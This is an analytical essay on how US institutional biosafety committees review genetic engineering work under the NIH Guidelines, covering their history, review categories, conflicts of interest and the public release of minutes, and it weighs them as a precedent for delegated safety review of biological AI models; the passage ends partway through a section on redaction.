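# Institutional biosafety committees as a precedent for delegated review of biological AI models

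## How the NIH Guidelines hand biosafety review to local committees

An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) has at least five members, two of them unaffiliated with the institution, and reviews the institution's genetic engineering work for safety. American universities and hospitals have had such committees since 1976, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, made them a condition of its grants. This is a form of delegated oversight, in which NIH writes the rules and committees outside government apply them to experiments that their own colleagues propose.

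Governments may come to want safety reviews of biological AI models without conducting the reviews themselves. They could delegate the work to committees inside the organisations that build or use the models, or to private evaluators they accredit. People have little experience with either approach, but biosafety committees have done comparable work in a neighbouring field for fifty years, and people have learned a good deal about how it works in practice.

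A biological AI model is an AI model trained mainly on biological data, such as genome or protein sequences, to predict or design biological molecules. Researchers use these models to estimate how a mutation affects a protein, predict a protein's shape, or propose sequences not found in nature. The uses are mostly medical and industrial, but the case for reviewing the models rests on the same abilities. A model that helps a company redesign the shell of a therapeutic virus so that patients' antibodies no longer recognise it could in principle help someone make a harmful virus escape immunity. How much it would help is disputed, and someone would still have to produce the design in a laboratory before it could hurt anyone. But developers cannot recall a model once they have released it for download, so a review after release comes too late to prevent much harm.

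### From a moratorium to a condition of funding

The committees grew out of scientists' calls for limits on their own work. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer developed ways of joining DNA from different organisms to make recombinant DNA. Berg had planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the altered bacteria might infect laboratory workers, and he did not carry out the last step. In 1974 Berg and other leading researchers published a letter calling for a voluntary moratorium on such experiments until scientists understood the risks better. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists with some lawyers and physicians, met at Asilomar in California to decide how the work could resume. Their main principle was that containment should be as strict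 as the estimated risk of the experiment required. They added biological barriers, such as host bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, to the physical ones.

NIH formed a Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in 1974. The committee's guidelines appeared in 1976 and required funded institutions to set up IBCs (Resnik, 2024, *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*). The guidelines are now titled the NIH Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules.

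In 1977 Senator Edward Kennedy proposed to put recombinant DNA research under an independent federal commission. Many biologists lobbied against the bill, and neither it nor any of its rivals became law, which left the United States with guidelines that lack the force of regulation. Caruso, Myatt and Bierer (2020), in *Innovation in biosafety oversight*, attribute the bills' failure partly to the success of the framework that NIH had already built. They write as insiders, having helped to draft a review agreement among Boston committees, and their explanation leaves out the lobbying.

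Under the April 2024 edition of the NIH Guidelines, an institution that receives any NIH support for research with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids (spliced or chemically made DNA or RNA) must apply the Guidelines to all such research that it conducts or sponsors, whoever funds it. A university with a single NIH grant for gene cloning must therefore send a recombinant DNA project through the same committee even if a drug company pays for it. The Guidelines also apply to NIH-funded research abroad, and to human trials of materials developed with NIH funds if the institution that developed them sponsors or takes part in the trial. NIH only encourages companies with no NIH support for this kind of work to comply, but Caruso and colleagues point to Cambridge and Boston, where local law imposes duties on laboratories that NIH's conditions don't cover.

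The Guidelines also don't cover research done wholly by computation, which matters for AI. For NIH's purposes, research begins when someone introduces the nucleic acids into organisms, cells or viruses. Nucleic acids that stay outside these, and that nobody has modified to get through a cell membrane, are exempt. A scientist who uses a model to design a new viral protein therefore doesn't need the committee's review until somebody builds the gene and puts it into a cell.

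### Risk groups and biosafety levels

The NIH Guidelines sort experiments mainly by two four-step scales, which are easy to confuse. A risk group ranks a biological agent by the harm it can do to people. A biosafety level (BSL) is a set of laboratory precautions. In the table, the risk groups and their examples come from the NIH Guidelines, and the precautions come from Resnik, who condenses a manual of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

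| | Risk group: what the agent does | Agents in the group | Biosafety level: typical precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does not cause disease in healthy adults | Adeno-associated virus; harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli* | Standard good practice; surfaces that clean easily |
| 2 | Causes disease that is rarely serious, often with a treatment or vaccine | *Salmonella*, measles virus, most influenza viruses | Hand-washing sinks, eye-wash stations, equipment to decontaminate waste |
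| 3 | Causes serious or lethal disease, for which a treatment or vaccine may exist | Tuberculosis, HIV, the SARS virus, the 1918 influenza virus | Work inside biosafety cabinets; controlled air flow, filtered ventilation |
| 4 | Likely to cause serious or lethal disease, usually with no treatment or vaccine | Ebola, Marburg and Lassa viruses | Isolated zone or separate building; cabinets or full-body suits with their own air; decontamination on leaving |

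An agent's risk group and the biosafety level for working with it often have the same number, but they can differ because containment depends as much on what people do with the agent as on the agent itself. HIV is a Risk Group 3 agent, yet NIH recommends BSL-2 for handling patients' blood samples that may contain it. For growing research quantities of the virus, NIH recommends a BSL-2 room with BSL-3 practices, and it recommends a full BSL-3 facility only for industrial volumes or concentrated preparations. Dengue virus is in Risk Group 2, and laboratories may culture it at BSL-2, but NIH recommends stricter containment for studies that inject it into animals or examine its transmission.

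NIH acknowledges that the ranking has limits. It is based on an agent's effect on healthy adults and does not account for pregnancy, weak immunity or existing disease. An agent missing from the lists does not fall into Risk Group 1 by default, so someone has to assess it. The Guidelines describe risk assessment as "ultimately a subjective process", which explains why a committee is needed.

The NIH Guidelines come close to the problem that biological AI models raise when they discuss organisms built from so many sources that no parent agent is obvious. NIH advises looking first at the risk groups of the organisms that supplied the sequences, then at the functions those sequences may encode, such as virulence or ease of spread. The starting assumption should be that every sequence will work as it did in its original host, though NIH warns that a combination may be more dangerous than any of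 its parts. This advice is sensible for combinations of natural genes, but a sequence proposed by a model may have no original host. In that case the first step provides little information, and the assessment depends on predicting function.

### The path of one protocol

Suppose a neuroscientist at a university with NIH funding wants to inject mice with a virus carrying a gene that may protect nerve cells. The virus is a vector, a vehicle for delivering genes, derived from adeno-associated virus (AAV). Laboratories use AAV vectors widely because they infect both dividing and non-dividing cells. According to the University of Virginia's *Guidelines for Biosafety Level Assignment of Adeno-Associated Viral Vectors* (2013), AAV can replicate only where a second, "helper" virus is present, such as an adenovirus or herpes simplex.

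Under the Guidelines, the principal investigator, who runs the project, must make the first judgement on the risk group, containment level and laboratory practices. NIH places all natural types of AAV in Risk Group 1. A vector made from AAV also belongs there if the inserted gene does not code for a toxin or a potentially tumour-causing product and the laboratory made the vector without a helper virus. The investigator's gene is not known to code for either, and she made the vector without a helper virus, so she proposes BSL-1.

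The researcher must then work out which part of Section III of the Guidelines covers her experiment, because that determines who has to approve it and when.

| Category | Typical experiment | Who must approve |
|---|---|---|
| III-A | Giving a microbe a drug resistance that it is not known to acquire naturally, where this could weaken control of disease | The NIH Director, after at least 15 days of public comment, and the IBC, before work starts |
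| III-B | Cloning genes for extremely potent toxins, such as botulinum toxin | NIH's Office of Science Policy (OSP) and the IBC, before work starts |
| III-C | Putting engineered genetic material into human participants | The IBC at the trial site and all other regulators concerned, before work starts |
| III-D | Modifying agents of Risk Groups 2 to 4; most work with whole animals; cultures of more than 10 litres | The IBC, before work starts |
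| III-E | Growing up to two-thirds of a viral genome in cells with no helper virus; making transgenic rodents at BSL-1 | The IBC, but the investigator may start on the day she files |
| III-F | Molecules outside any cell; much routine cloning in a standard strain of *E. coli* | Nobody; the work is exempt |

OSP is the NIH office that registers the committees and is responsible for the Guidelines. OSP and the NIH Director review individual experiments only in the top two rows and in a few special cases, such as work with certain restricted animal and plant pathogens. The local committee decides on all other experiments that need approval.

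Injecting a gene into a living mouse is III-D work, so our neuroscientist needs approval before she begins. Other uses of the same vector would fall under other rows. Using it only on cells in a dish might well be exempt, because AAV vectors keep little of the viral genome and NIH exempts most tissue-culture work with less than half of a viral genome. Giving it to patients would come under III-C.

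For categories III-A to III-E, the committee reviews the investigator's choice of category, but an investigator who wrongly believes that her work is exempt files nothing for the committee to review. Institutions know about this weakness. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026), for instance, instructs researchers who are unsure of their category to register the experiment anyway. This helps when researchers have doubts, but not when they are confident and mistaken.

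The principal investigator files a signed and dated registration document with the institutional biosafety committee. It lists the source of the DNA, the nature of the inserted sequences, the host and vector, the protein that any foreign gene will produce, and the planned containment conditions.

The committee must make its own assessment of the containment level rather than adopt the investigator's. It also assesses the facilities, the procedures, and the staff's training. Members may read the papers beforehand and exchange comments by email, but NIH's *FAQs About IBC Meetings and Minutes* don't allow them to vote that way. They must meet, in person or by telephone or video, so that someone can take minutes. NIH leaves the quorum and the number of meetings a year to the institution, but recommends that at least one unaffiliated member attend every meeting. At present no single member or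 subgroup may approve a project for the committee, although a draft policy that NIH (2026) released for comment would allow this for some lower-risk work.

The containment a committee requires for a researcher's mouse work with adeno-associated viral (AAV) vectors depends on where she works. The University of Utah's *Recombinant Adeno-Associated Viral Vectors*, a fact sheet for researchers, sets biosafety level 1 (BSL-1) as the minimum for AAV, with exceptions for cases such as toxin or cancer genes. Under the University of Toledo's *IBC AAV Guidance*, the committee considers BSL-1 only if three criteria are met, including the absence of any helper virus during production. It also considers whether the vector was grown in human or insect cells. According to the University of Pittsburgh's *IBC Guidance AAV Usage* (2011), which the committee there last revised in November 2020, that committee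 had historically assigned all AAV work to BSL-2. The guidance notes that NIH lists AAV in Risk Group 1 but cites other federal safety rules as the reason for the higher level.

These three published policies are not a representative sample, and none of them is evidence of a mistake. NIH intends the Guidelines as a minimum that institutions may exceed, and a committee that worries about human pathogens in the cells used to grow the vector has a reasonable argument for doing so. Still, the same experiment with the same virus can face different requirements in Pittsburgh and Salt Lake City, and nobody is responsible for deciding which committee judged better. A committee can raise containment on its own authority, but it generally needs NIH's consent to go below the level the Guidelines specify. The exceptions are narrow, such as certain experiments that clone a pathogen's DNA into harmless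 bacteria.

**Decision and conditions.** The committee notifies the investigator of its decision. It can approve the work at the containment level she proposed or require a higher one. If the Guidelines do not explicitly cover that kind of experiment, the committee may not let it begin until NIH has set the containment requirements. For wet laboratories, this rule addresses a problem that any system of local review will face when the science advances faster than the rules.

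**Amendments.** Approval covers only the protocol as filed. If, six months later, she wants to swap her gene for one that codes for a growth factor with a suspected role in tumours, she has to return to the committee first, because a change in the source of the DNA or in the host and vector needs its own approval. The swap would also remove one of the two conditions that kept her vector in Risk Group 1. The committee is supposed to review running projects periodically, but the Guidelines do not set the interval. The biological safety officer, a specialist who must sit on the committee, is responsible for inspecting laboratories regularly. But NIH requires an institution to appoint one only if it works at BSL-3 or BSL-4, grows cultures of more than 10 litres, or uses gene drives (genetic elements engineered to spread through a population faster than ordinary inheritance allows). A university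 that did nothing riskier than this mouse study would not need one.

Institutions must report significant accidents, illnesses, problems and violations to OSP within thirty days. They must immediately report an overt exposure at BSL-2, and even a potential exposure at BSL-3 or BSL-4. If the committee had put the mice at BSL-2, the university would have to report immediately that a technician had pricked a finger on a loaded syringe. At BSL-1 it would have thirty days, and would first have to decide whether the accident was significant. The committee's choice of level therefore also affects how soon NIH learns of an accident, and perhaps whether it learns at all.

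### Members, conflicts of interest and minutes

The committee's five or more members must collectively have the expertise to assess recombinant DNA research and identify risks to public health and the environment. Some work requires specialists, such as experts in plant or animal containment, and a committee reviewing a human trial may bring in a consultant if it lacks the needed expertise. The two unaffiliated members represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. For these seats, NIH suggests local public health officials, members of local government bodies, or residents active in medical or environmental matters. It also recommends, but does not require, including a member of the laboratory technical staff, who are the most likely to suffer needlestick injuries.

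Under the conflict-of-interest rule, members may not take part in reviewing a project if they are engaged in it, expect to be, or have a direct financial interest in it, except to supply information the committee requests. The rule does not cover the interest most members share as employees of the institution whose research they review and whose grants depend on that research going ahead. The Guidelines' only structural safeguard against this shared interest is the two outside members, who can be outvoted three to two on every decision of a five-person committee.

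For companies that follow the Guidelines voluntarily, NIH relaxes the rule further. Affiliated members may help approve a project in which they have a direct financial interest, as long as they do not work on it. A company may also pay people for serving on the committee without making them affiliated members. NIH made these allowances because commercial organisations have special concerns, including protecting proprietary data. The allowances are relevant to AI because companies develop many of the strongest models, and a company's reviewers would often be shareholders.

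The community membership requirement also makes it difficult for institutions to share reviews, as Caruso and colleagues found. Sixteen legally independent institutions in Boston and Cambridge, with five committees among them, wanted one committee to be able to review a shared study on behalf of the rest. A working group spent two years on the agreement. OSP confirmed that the reviewing committee would still need outside members from the local community of each institution that relied on it, which confined the scheme to a single metropolitan area. Caruso and colleagues asked NIH to let outside members represent communities in general, at least for projects that involve no BSL-4 agents, bioterrorism agents or new buildings. They also noted a lack of published evidence that review by several committees makes a study safer. This is a fair objection to duplicate review, but the lack of studies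 doesn't show that it has no benefit. The local rule makes sense for a laboratory, because a leak would harm its neighbours, but it is hard to say who would count as the local community for a downloadable model.

Openness was meant to make up for some of what the structure lacks. NIH encourages institutions to open meetings to the public when they can still protect privacy and trade secrets. It requires them to give the minutes to anyone who asks and, since June 2025, to post the minutes of new meetings online. NIH expects the minutes to record the main points of discussion and the reasons for the committee's decisions, along with details such as the agent, the host and vector, the section of the Guidelines that applies, the containment level and the training of the staff. The minutes don't have to be a transcript or attribute remarks to individuals. Institutions may redact trade secrets,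 home addresses and details that would directly compromise security, but not information that is already public, such as the names of members and investigators or the agents they work with.

### What NIH keeps in its own hands

Each committee must register with OSP. The institution files a roster with a short biography of each member and updates it every year, and OSP approves the membership if it meets the requirements. This process checks who sits on the committee, but the Guidelines give NIH little routine role in checking how well it decides. NIH must certify and periodically inspect BSL-4 laboratories, the small number that handle the most dangerous agents, and it inspects other facilities "as deemed necessary". Nothing in the Guidelines commits NIH to regularly auditing whether committees do their work, without waiting for a complaint or an accident.

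NIH therefore gets most of its information from the institutions' incident reports and annual rosters, or from complaints. Anyone may report a breach of the Guidelines to OSP and to the institution. The institution then takes appropriate action, generally through the IBC, so an IBC may end up investigating its own failure of oversight. The institution also sends OSP a full report with recommendations.

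If an institution breaks the rules, NIH may suspend, limit or end its funding for the project concerned and for other recombinant or synthetic nucleic acid research there. It may instead require the institution to get NIH's approval in advance for some or all such projects, which in effect takes back the authority it had delegated. A breach in a privately funded project puts the institution's NIH funding at the same risk, but the threat works only on institutions that have NIH funding to lose. NIH also has good reason to hesitate before ending a university's grants over one laboratory's lapse, because that would punish many people who had nothing to do with it. Requiring prior approval is more proportionate, though it takes up NIH staff time that delegation was designed to save.

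### The end of federal case review in 2019

Until 2019, one class of research, human gene transfer, went to NIH as well as to the local committee. This means putting engineered genetic material into people, usually to treat a disease. Investigators had to submit their trial protocols to both NIH and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, and NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee could discuss individual protocols in public. A UTHealth Houston summary of the 2018 rules lists three bodies for such a trial: the IBC; the institutional review board (IRB), which reviews research on human participants; and the federal advisory committee "if applicable".

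In April 2019 NIH (2019) removed the federal step, so investigators no longer send it their gene transfer protocols, annual reports or notices of adverse events, and the advisory committee no longer reviews individual trials. NIH gave duplication as its main reason, because the FDA was receiving the same documents and no other area of clinical research had to report twice. It added that the field had matured, with licensed products on the market, and that there was "not sufficient evidence to justify the unique oversight" that gene transfer had received. It also renamed the advisory committee and made it a forum on emerging biotechnologies in general.

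The proposal drew 43 public comments, few of them wholly for or against. Several commenters said that the federal advisory committee's public discussions had guided IBCs in their reviews. A few said that IBCs lacked the expertise to review clinical protocols and relied on the committee for it. Some wanted IBCs to keep the option of referring difficult trials for federal review, especially those involving children, and others suggested a standing expert panel that IBCs could consult. Another group was more concerned about losing a public forum while genome editing was raising new questions. One commenter noted that the committee had reviewed few protocols in public since a 2016 rule change, and suggested that its members might have chosen more if they had been given the opportunity.

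NIH kept its position. It replied that IBCs had always reviewed these trials, whether or not the federal committee also did, and that claiming they could not manage alone "undermines the authority of the IBC". It added that they could bring in outside experts whenever they needed them. NIH did agree that the committees' role in gene transfer needed further thought, and it kept available, as optional guidance, parts of the list of documents that investigators used to submit.

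Commenters had questioned whether IBCs could review a trial well without the federal discussion to rely on. NIH's reply that IBCs had formally reviewed every trial establishes their authority but does not answer that question. NIH's argument about duplication was stronger, at least for safety reports that the FDA would see anyway. NIH had also run a database of gene transfer trials, with detailed information on the vectors, that no other body supplied. Commenters wanted to keep it as a resource for IBCs, but NIH stopped updating it because the change meant it no longer received protocols.

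Approval by a registered local committee is still required. Marshall University's *April 2019 Amendment of the NIH Guidelines* explains to researchers that even a site that conducts only gene transfer trials must have an IBC registered with OSP. That committee is now usually the only reviewer of biosafety, as opposed to the product's safety and efficacy, so Caruso and colleagues judge that local review has become more important.

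### Hazards the Guidelines do not cover

The Guidelines cover engineered nucleic acids, so NIH does not require a laboratory that grows an unmodified pathogen to consult an IBC, even though its work may be far more dangerous than our neuroscientist's experiments with mice. Since 2002, federal law has separately imposed controls on anyone who holds one of the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, listed as "select agents", which include anthrax and Ebola. A good deal of ordinary microbiology falls outside both the Guidelines and these controls.

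Many institutions have voluntarily extended their committees' review beyond recombinant research, which the Guidelines allow by stating that a committee's responsibilities "need not be restricted" to it. Resnik writes that most IBCs also oversee other dangerous biological work, such as the collection and storage of deadly pathogens. NIH said in its 2019 notice that many committees review all pathogen research, engineered or not, and Caruso and colleagues call the review of biological agents best practice and often an institutional requirement. In its *Implementation Update* (2025), NIH put the number of committees in the thousands and said they had "voluntarily expanded their roles" as new research approaches arose. These are impressions from people who know the system well, without counts of how many committees have broader roles, and "most" and "many" may hide a good deal of variation between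 a large medical school and a small college. NIH's 2026 draft policy would make review of disease-causing wild-type agents compulsory, which suggests that NIH considers voluntary coverage insufficient.

The voluntary extension of committee review to work outside the NIH Guidelines is a point in favor of delegated oversight, because local bodies noticed a gap in the federal rules and covered it without being told to. The resulting oversight is uneven, however, and NIH cannot withhold funding under the Guidelines for a poor review of work they do not cover. Institutions can also reverse the extension.

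The same permission would let a university have its IBC review its biological AI models now, without any change in federal rules. The committee would then be judging the risks of software, though its required expertise is in recombinant DNA and laboratory containment.

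## What requests for committee records have shown

Outsiders have done much of the checking that the NIH Guidelines do not provide for. The Guidelines entitle anyone to request IBC minutes, and campaigners and reporters spent two decades doing so to find out whether the committees met at all. *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022), an investigation by the science magazine Undark, quotes Jessica Tucker, then acting deputy director of NIH's Office of Science Policy, on why NIH did not check for itself: "we don't conduct audits, because that isn't really our role as a funder".

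### The Sunshine Project's letters

In January 2004 Edward Hammond, director of the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, began faxing IBCs at universities, research institutes, government laboratories and companies to ask for the minutes of their last two meetings. Undark reports that he faxed 390 committees, while *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds*, a summary of Hammond's report in the student newspaper The UCSD Guardian, gives the number as 439. Biosafety officers debated on mailing lists whether to answer, and one vowed to do so only if NIH ordered it.

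Hammond assessed 218 colleges and universities by how they responded to his requests for committee minutes. Field's *Biosafety Committees Come Under Scrutiny*, in the *Chronicle of Higher Education*, reported that 82% of public universities and 79% of private ones eventually replied, compared with 45% of biotechnology companies. But only two-thirds of the public universities and 57% of the private ones sent what Hammond wanted, which was minutes showing a committee reviewing actual projects. The rest ignored him, refused, found no minutes, or sent minutes that dealt with administrative matters. The UCSD Guardian, citing his report, said that fewer than 5% of committees offered an "adequate" level of public oversight. That figure rates openness on his group's own scale, so it doesn't mean that the other committees were idle.

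Utah State University, whose virology institute advertised its collection of biological weapons agents, answered Edward Hammond's request for committee records with minutes from February 2004 and a list of projects approved between 1998 and 2003. Hammond (2007), in *Written Testimony of Edward Hammond*, told a House subcommittee that the only minutes the university could produce came from an emergency meeting, the committee's first ever, called because of his request. At that meeting the committee's leaders gave members a list of the projects they had supposedly approved over the previous six and a half years. By the university's own account, the committee had approved at least 48 projects before anyone organised it. The University of Hawaii's biosafety officer sent Hammond minutes of two meetings and later acknowledged that he had written them from memory for Hammond's benefit.

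Universities and NIH replied that many institutions had misread the rules. Tulane's committee chairman told Field that members had conducted business by telephone and email until 2004. Rockefeller University said its committee had reviewed 161 projects between January 2000 and July 2004, although it had minutes for only one meeting. The Medical College of Wisconsin counted 222 reviews but could document them only with approval letters. NIH officials said the Guidelines were broad enough to allow several interpretations.

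This defence has some merit. The Guidelines did not specify how a committee should meet, and NIH clarified several of the disputed points only after Hammond's letters had gone out. In a memo of 14 May (Patterson 2004, *Minutes of Institutional Biosafety Committee Meetings*), NIH told institutions that they should not normally make people travel to read minutes, which was the only access that Washington University in St Louis had offered Hammond. It also told them to charge no more than the cost of supplying copies, and to treat any person or organisation as a member of the public. In December, NIH reminded them in a second memo (Patterson 2004, *Recombinant DNA Research and Institutional Biosafety Committees*) that compliance included making sure the committee did its work. Tulane and Rockefeller both said that their committees began meeting in person after the new guidance. But the Guidelines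 already required institutions to hand over minutes, and they cannot be read to allow approvals by a committee that does not yet exist.

### No committee, no meetings or no records

The institutions that replied to Hammond were in very different situations, with equally different consequences for safety, but people who cite these results often treat "no minutes" as a single finding.

| What the institution had | Cases from Hammond's requests | Consequence |
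|---|---|---|
| No committee | Avanir Pharmaceuticals and four other San Diego companies with federal grants | Nobody outside the project has a duty to question the investigator's judgement |
| A committee that did not meet | Mount Sinai Medical Center; the University of Georgia before March 2006 | The same, though NIH's register suggests otherwise |
| Review by email, telephone or one person | Tulane; Rockefeller; North Carolina State, where the chair approved a year's projects alone | Someone assesses the work, but members don't discuss it together and leave no minutes |
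| A working committee that withheld its records | University of California campuses, which edited their minutes heavily | Reviews may be sound, but outsiders cannot check them |

From outside, an inactive committee can look like a secretive one. Mount Sinai first said that its minutes were available only on a "need to know basis", then disclosed after a long correspondence that it had none because its committee did not meet. Hammond conceded that he could not tell whether institutions such as Princeton and Indiana University, which blacked out their minutes or left out the substance, were withholding information or concealing that their committees did little.

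A reply to a records request can also give false reassurance. AlphaVax, a vaccine company with about $42 million in NIH grants, conceded that its registered committee had not met since May 2003. Yet according to a company memo, the committee "met and reviewed" a change to one project on 12 July 2006. Staff had emailed documents to the members and then filed a memo recording approval.

Hammond campaigned for binding rules and chose which cases to put before Congress. Most of his facts, however, come from the institutions' own letters. Several universities confirmed the facts to Field but disputed what they meant.

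### Matching minutes against grants

Hammond tried to find out whether committees were reviewing the work they should. The *Sunshine Project 2006 IBC Survey* (2006) announced letters to all 444 committees then registered with NIH. He asked for three years of minutes and picked out 100 institutions with laboratories at BSL-3 or above. He then searched three public databases for those institutions' federal grants that appeared to require BSL-3, and checked the minutes for a review of each.

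He found no such grants at 32 of the 100 institutions. Of the other 68, only 2 had minutes showing a review of every grant, 11 showed reviews of most, 28 showed reviews of fewer than half, and 27 showed none.

The result is alarming, but a grant with no match in the minutes may still have been reviewed. One protocol may cover several grants and have a different title from any of them. Many minutes also had too little detail to match to a grant. Only 27 of the 100 committees routinely named the organisms involved, as NIH advised, and 12 described the host and vector. Thirty-three committees reviewed only recombinant DNA work, which left out grants for research on unmodified pathogens. Hammond regarded review of that research as federal policy, but the Guidelines did not require it. He wrote that local oversight "could only be verified" for all relevant grants in 2 cases of 100, which describes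 what an outsider could establish from the paperwork.

In the same sample, 60 of the 100 committees voluntarily reviewed other hazardous biological research as well as genetic engineering. The figure is now old, and it comes from institutions with high-containment laboratories, which had the strongest reasons to extend their reviews.

When minutes had substance, outsiders could use them to question a committee's judgement. Hammond found from minutes that the committee at the University of Wisconsin at Madison had approved work at BSL-3 in 2005 and 2006 on DNA copies of the entire Ebola genome, for which the Guidelines required BSL-4. A university spokesman told *The Scientist* (*Biosafety lapses prompt govt. review*) that the researchers had not tried to get round the rules, and that the problem emerged when the university itself asked to move the work to a lower level of containment. On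 either account, the committee had approved the wrong level even though it met and kept records.

Committee minutes also included reports of accidents. In March 2005, laboratory workers at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill were exposed to tuberculosis after an exhaust fan failed and someone had switched off the alarm. Hammond noted that his list of such accidents mostly covered institutions that had been more open about them than others. Ranking institutions by the accidents in their minutes would therefore penalise those that disclosed more. Two Texas institutions with BSL-3 laboratories told him that they had no record of any possible exposure in seven years, which he did not find credible.

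Companies that took part voluntarily could also avoid scrutiny by leaving NIH's register. Only 5 of the 20 largest independent American biotechnology firms had a registered committee, and the two that released minutes were both in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where local law makes the Guidelines mandatory. In November 2006 Hammond complained to NIH about 40 private-sector committees that had refused his requests. By September 2007, 8 had supplied at least some minutes and 17 had left the register without supplying any.

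### Undark's test in New York

In October 2021 an Undark reporter repeated the exercise on a small scale, asking eight institutions in the New York City area for recent minutes and permission to attend a meeting. None had sent minutes after six weeks and repeated reminders, and the first set arrived after nearly two months. Columbia University, New York Medical College, NYU Langone Health and Rockefeller eventually sent minutes and invitations. After almost five months, Weill Cornell Medicine said its minutes were ready to post. The committee at SUNY Downstate never replied, and the public contact address for the Albert Einstein College of Medicine rejected messages from outside.

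The reporter observed three meetings and described brisk discussion. Members at New York Medical College argued over whether a study with adeno-associated virus belonged at BSL-1 or BSL-2, a question on which the published policies in Pittsburgh and Salt Lake City differ. Members at NYU Langone examined the precautions for a strain of the COVID-19 virus adapted to infect mice. On Columbia's committee, a community member with experience of clinical research asked whether a laboratory that wanted to study both the SARS and MERS viruses could keep them from mixing. Committees include outside members to raise questions like this, although most local residents don't have that member's research experience.

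All three meetings were at institutions that had agreed to let a reporter in, and members knew they were being observed. NYU Langone's meeting was entirely virtual, but the reporter had to watch it from a conference room in Manhattan with a press officer, a biosafety administrator and a lawyer. These three meetings can't show how most committees behave. Columbia at first turned the reporter away, yet its committee proved to be working, so slowness and reluctance are poor evidence that a committee is idle. Eight institutions in one city are also too few to establish a national rate, and Undark found Georgia State, Vanderbilt and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill quicker to respond.

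### Posting minutes since June 2025

Hammond complained to NIH again in February 2025, this time that the University of Southern California had not answered his requests. NIH announced the posting rule a month later. It requires institutions to post minutes online as soon as the committee approves them and keep them there for at least five years. People must still request minutes of meetings held before 1 June 2025. The campaign group U.S. Right to Know, which publishes *Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC) meeting minutes*, continues to collect records through freedom of information requests, including 244 pages from the University of Texas Medical Branch at Galveston.

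NIH also began publishing the committees' rosters, with each member's name and role and contact details for the chair and the biological safety officer. In late May 2025, NIH's public list still named only the institutions, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Outsiders can now check in a few minutes whether an institution has a registered committee, which Hammond had to find out by fax and, in some cases, by filing a complaint.

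Nobody appears to have published a count of how many institutions comply with the posting rule. The nearest evidence is a memo to clients from WCG, a company that runs committees for a fee. In December 2025, NIH began requiring each committee's registration to include the web address of its minutes. WCG had been posting clients' minutes on its own site and entering that link. In the memo, *Public Posting of IBC Meeting Minutes on an Institutional Website*, Doyle (2026) told clients that NIH did not accept this because each institution must post on its own site, and acknowledged that many might find the change difficult and slow. The new registration field gives NIH an easy way to find committees with no web page, though an address doesn't guarantee that minutes are posted there.

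Individual institutions' pages show why a count would be hard to interpret. Kansas State University's *IBC Meeting Minutes* lists a meeting in every month from June 2025 to March 2026, while Middle Tennessee State University's *IBC Meeting Minutes* lists three between September 2025 and March 2026. James Madison University's committee meets only when researchers have submitted projects, and never in summer. The University of Louisiana at Lafayette has posted a notice that it has no approved minutes since the rule took effect. NIH sets no minimum number of meetings, so an empty page may reflect an inactive committee, a backlog of unapproved minutes or a campus with little to review. Portland State University's *meeting minutes* has a statement that the committee has not met in 2026, but it also links to minutes for July 2026.

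Some institutions were late in posting their minutes. More than a year after the deadline, a member of Touro University's committee was still drafting the text for the web page where minutes would go (*IBC meeting 7/21/26*, 2026). The minutes of that meeting identify attendees only by initials, although NIH does not let institutions withhold members' names. They also disclose problems that an institution anxious about its image might have left out. The committee needed another community member, and some researchers had ignored repeated requests to update their protocols.

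In 2004, Rockefeller University could document one biosafety committee meeting in four and a half years. Its *Institutional Biosafety Committee Minutes* lists four between July 2025 and January 2026. The requirement to post minutes doesn't explain the whole change, because the university had already resumed formal meetings after NIH's 2004 guidance, but anyone can now see the minutes without writing to request them.

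### Reading one committee's minutes

VA Greater Los Angeles Healthcare System's *IBC Minutes* give a fair idea of what the public can learn from posted minutes. On 11 February 2026, nine voting members, two of them community representatives, met for 24 minutes. Their main task was to decide how long an approval should last, which NIH leaves to each committee.

Members considered asking researchers to resubmit their applications every year. Some thought this pointless, because the content rarely changed and researchers would file amendments if it did. Others worried about losing track of high-risk studies. They settled on three years for most projects and one year for studies that call for dual-use screening, a check on whether someone could misuse the research to cause harm. The minutes record the decision, the objection and how members met it, as NIH wants minutes to do. They list nine votes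 in favour, none against and ten abstentions, although only nine voters were present, so the ten is presumably a slip for zero. They also give the 14 January meeting a closing time of 1:35 p.m., which is before its opening time of 2:08 p.m.

One project from January closely resembles the neuroscientist's experiment described earlier. The investigator planned to inject mouse brains with an AAV vector carrying genes for fluorescent markers. The committee assigned the project to BSL-1 and noted that the supplier tests its vectors for virus that can replicate. It asked for two corrections, a room number and a missed tick-box, and voted eight to none. The investigator was the committee's co-vice chair. The minutes list him as absent, so a reader can confirm that he did not vote on his own work.

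The minutes put the injections under Section III-E, whereas the neuroscientist's injections fell under III-D and had to wait for approval. The entry does not give a subsection, so an outsider cannot tell whether the committee made a mistake or relied on a detail missing from the summary. The entry also does not mention staff training, which NIH requires minutes to document, or discuss risk beyond describing the vector. The committee may have had nothing to discuss, since this is routine work, or the note-taker may have left the discussion out.

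Even full minutes can't show whether the laboratory follows its protocol, or whether researchers file the amendments that the three-year period depends on. In February the chair also agreed to write a screening form to determine which projects need the committee's review. Projects that the form screens out may never appear in the minutes, and an outsider would need something like Hammond's comparison with grant databases to notice them.

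### The dispute over redaction

Biosafety staff have reasons besides embarrassment to be cautious about releasing records. Minutes that identify the room where a laboratory keeps a dangerous pathogen could help a thief. Companies have trade secrets to protect, and researchers fear harassment. Undark magazine suggested that recent threats against virologists might have increased that fear. Rebecca Moritz, then biosafety director at Colorado State University, told the magazine that she favoured transparency as long as it did not endanger intellectual property, security or a researcher's personal safety.

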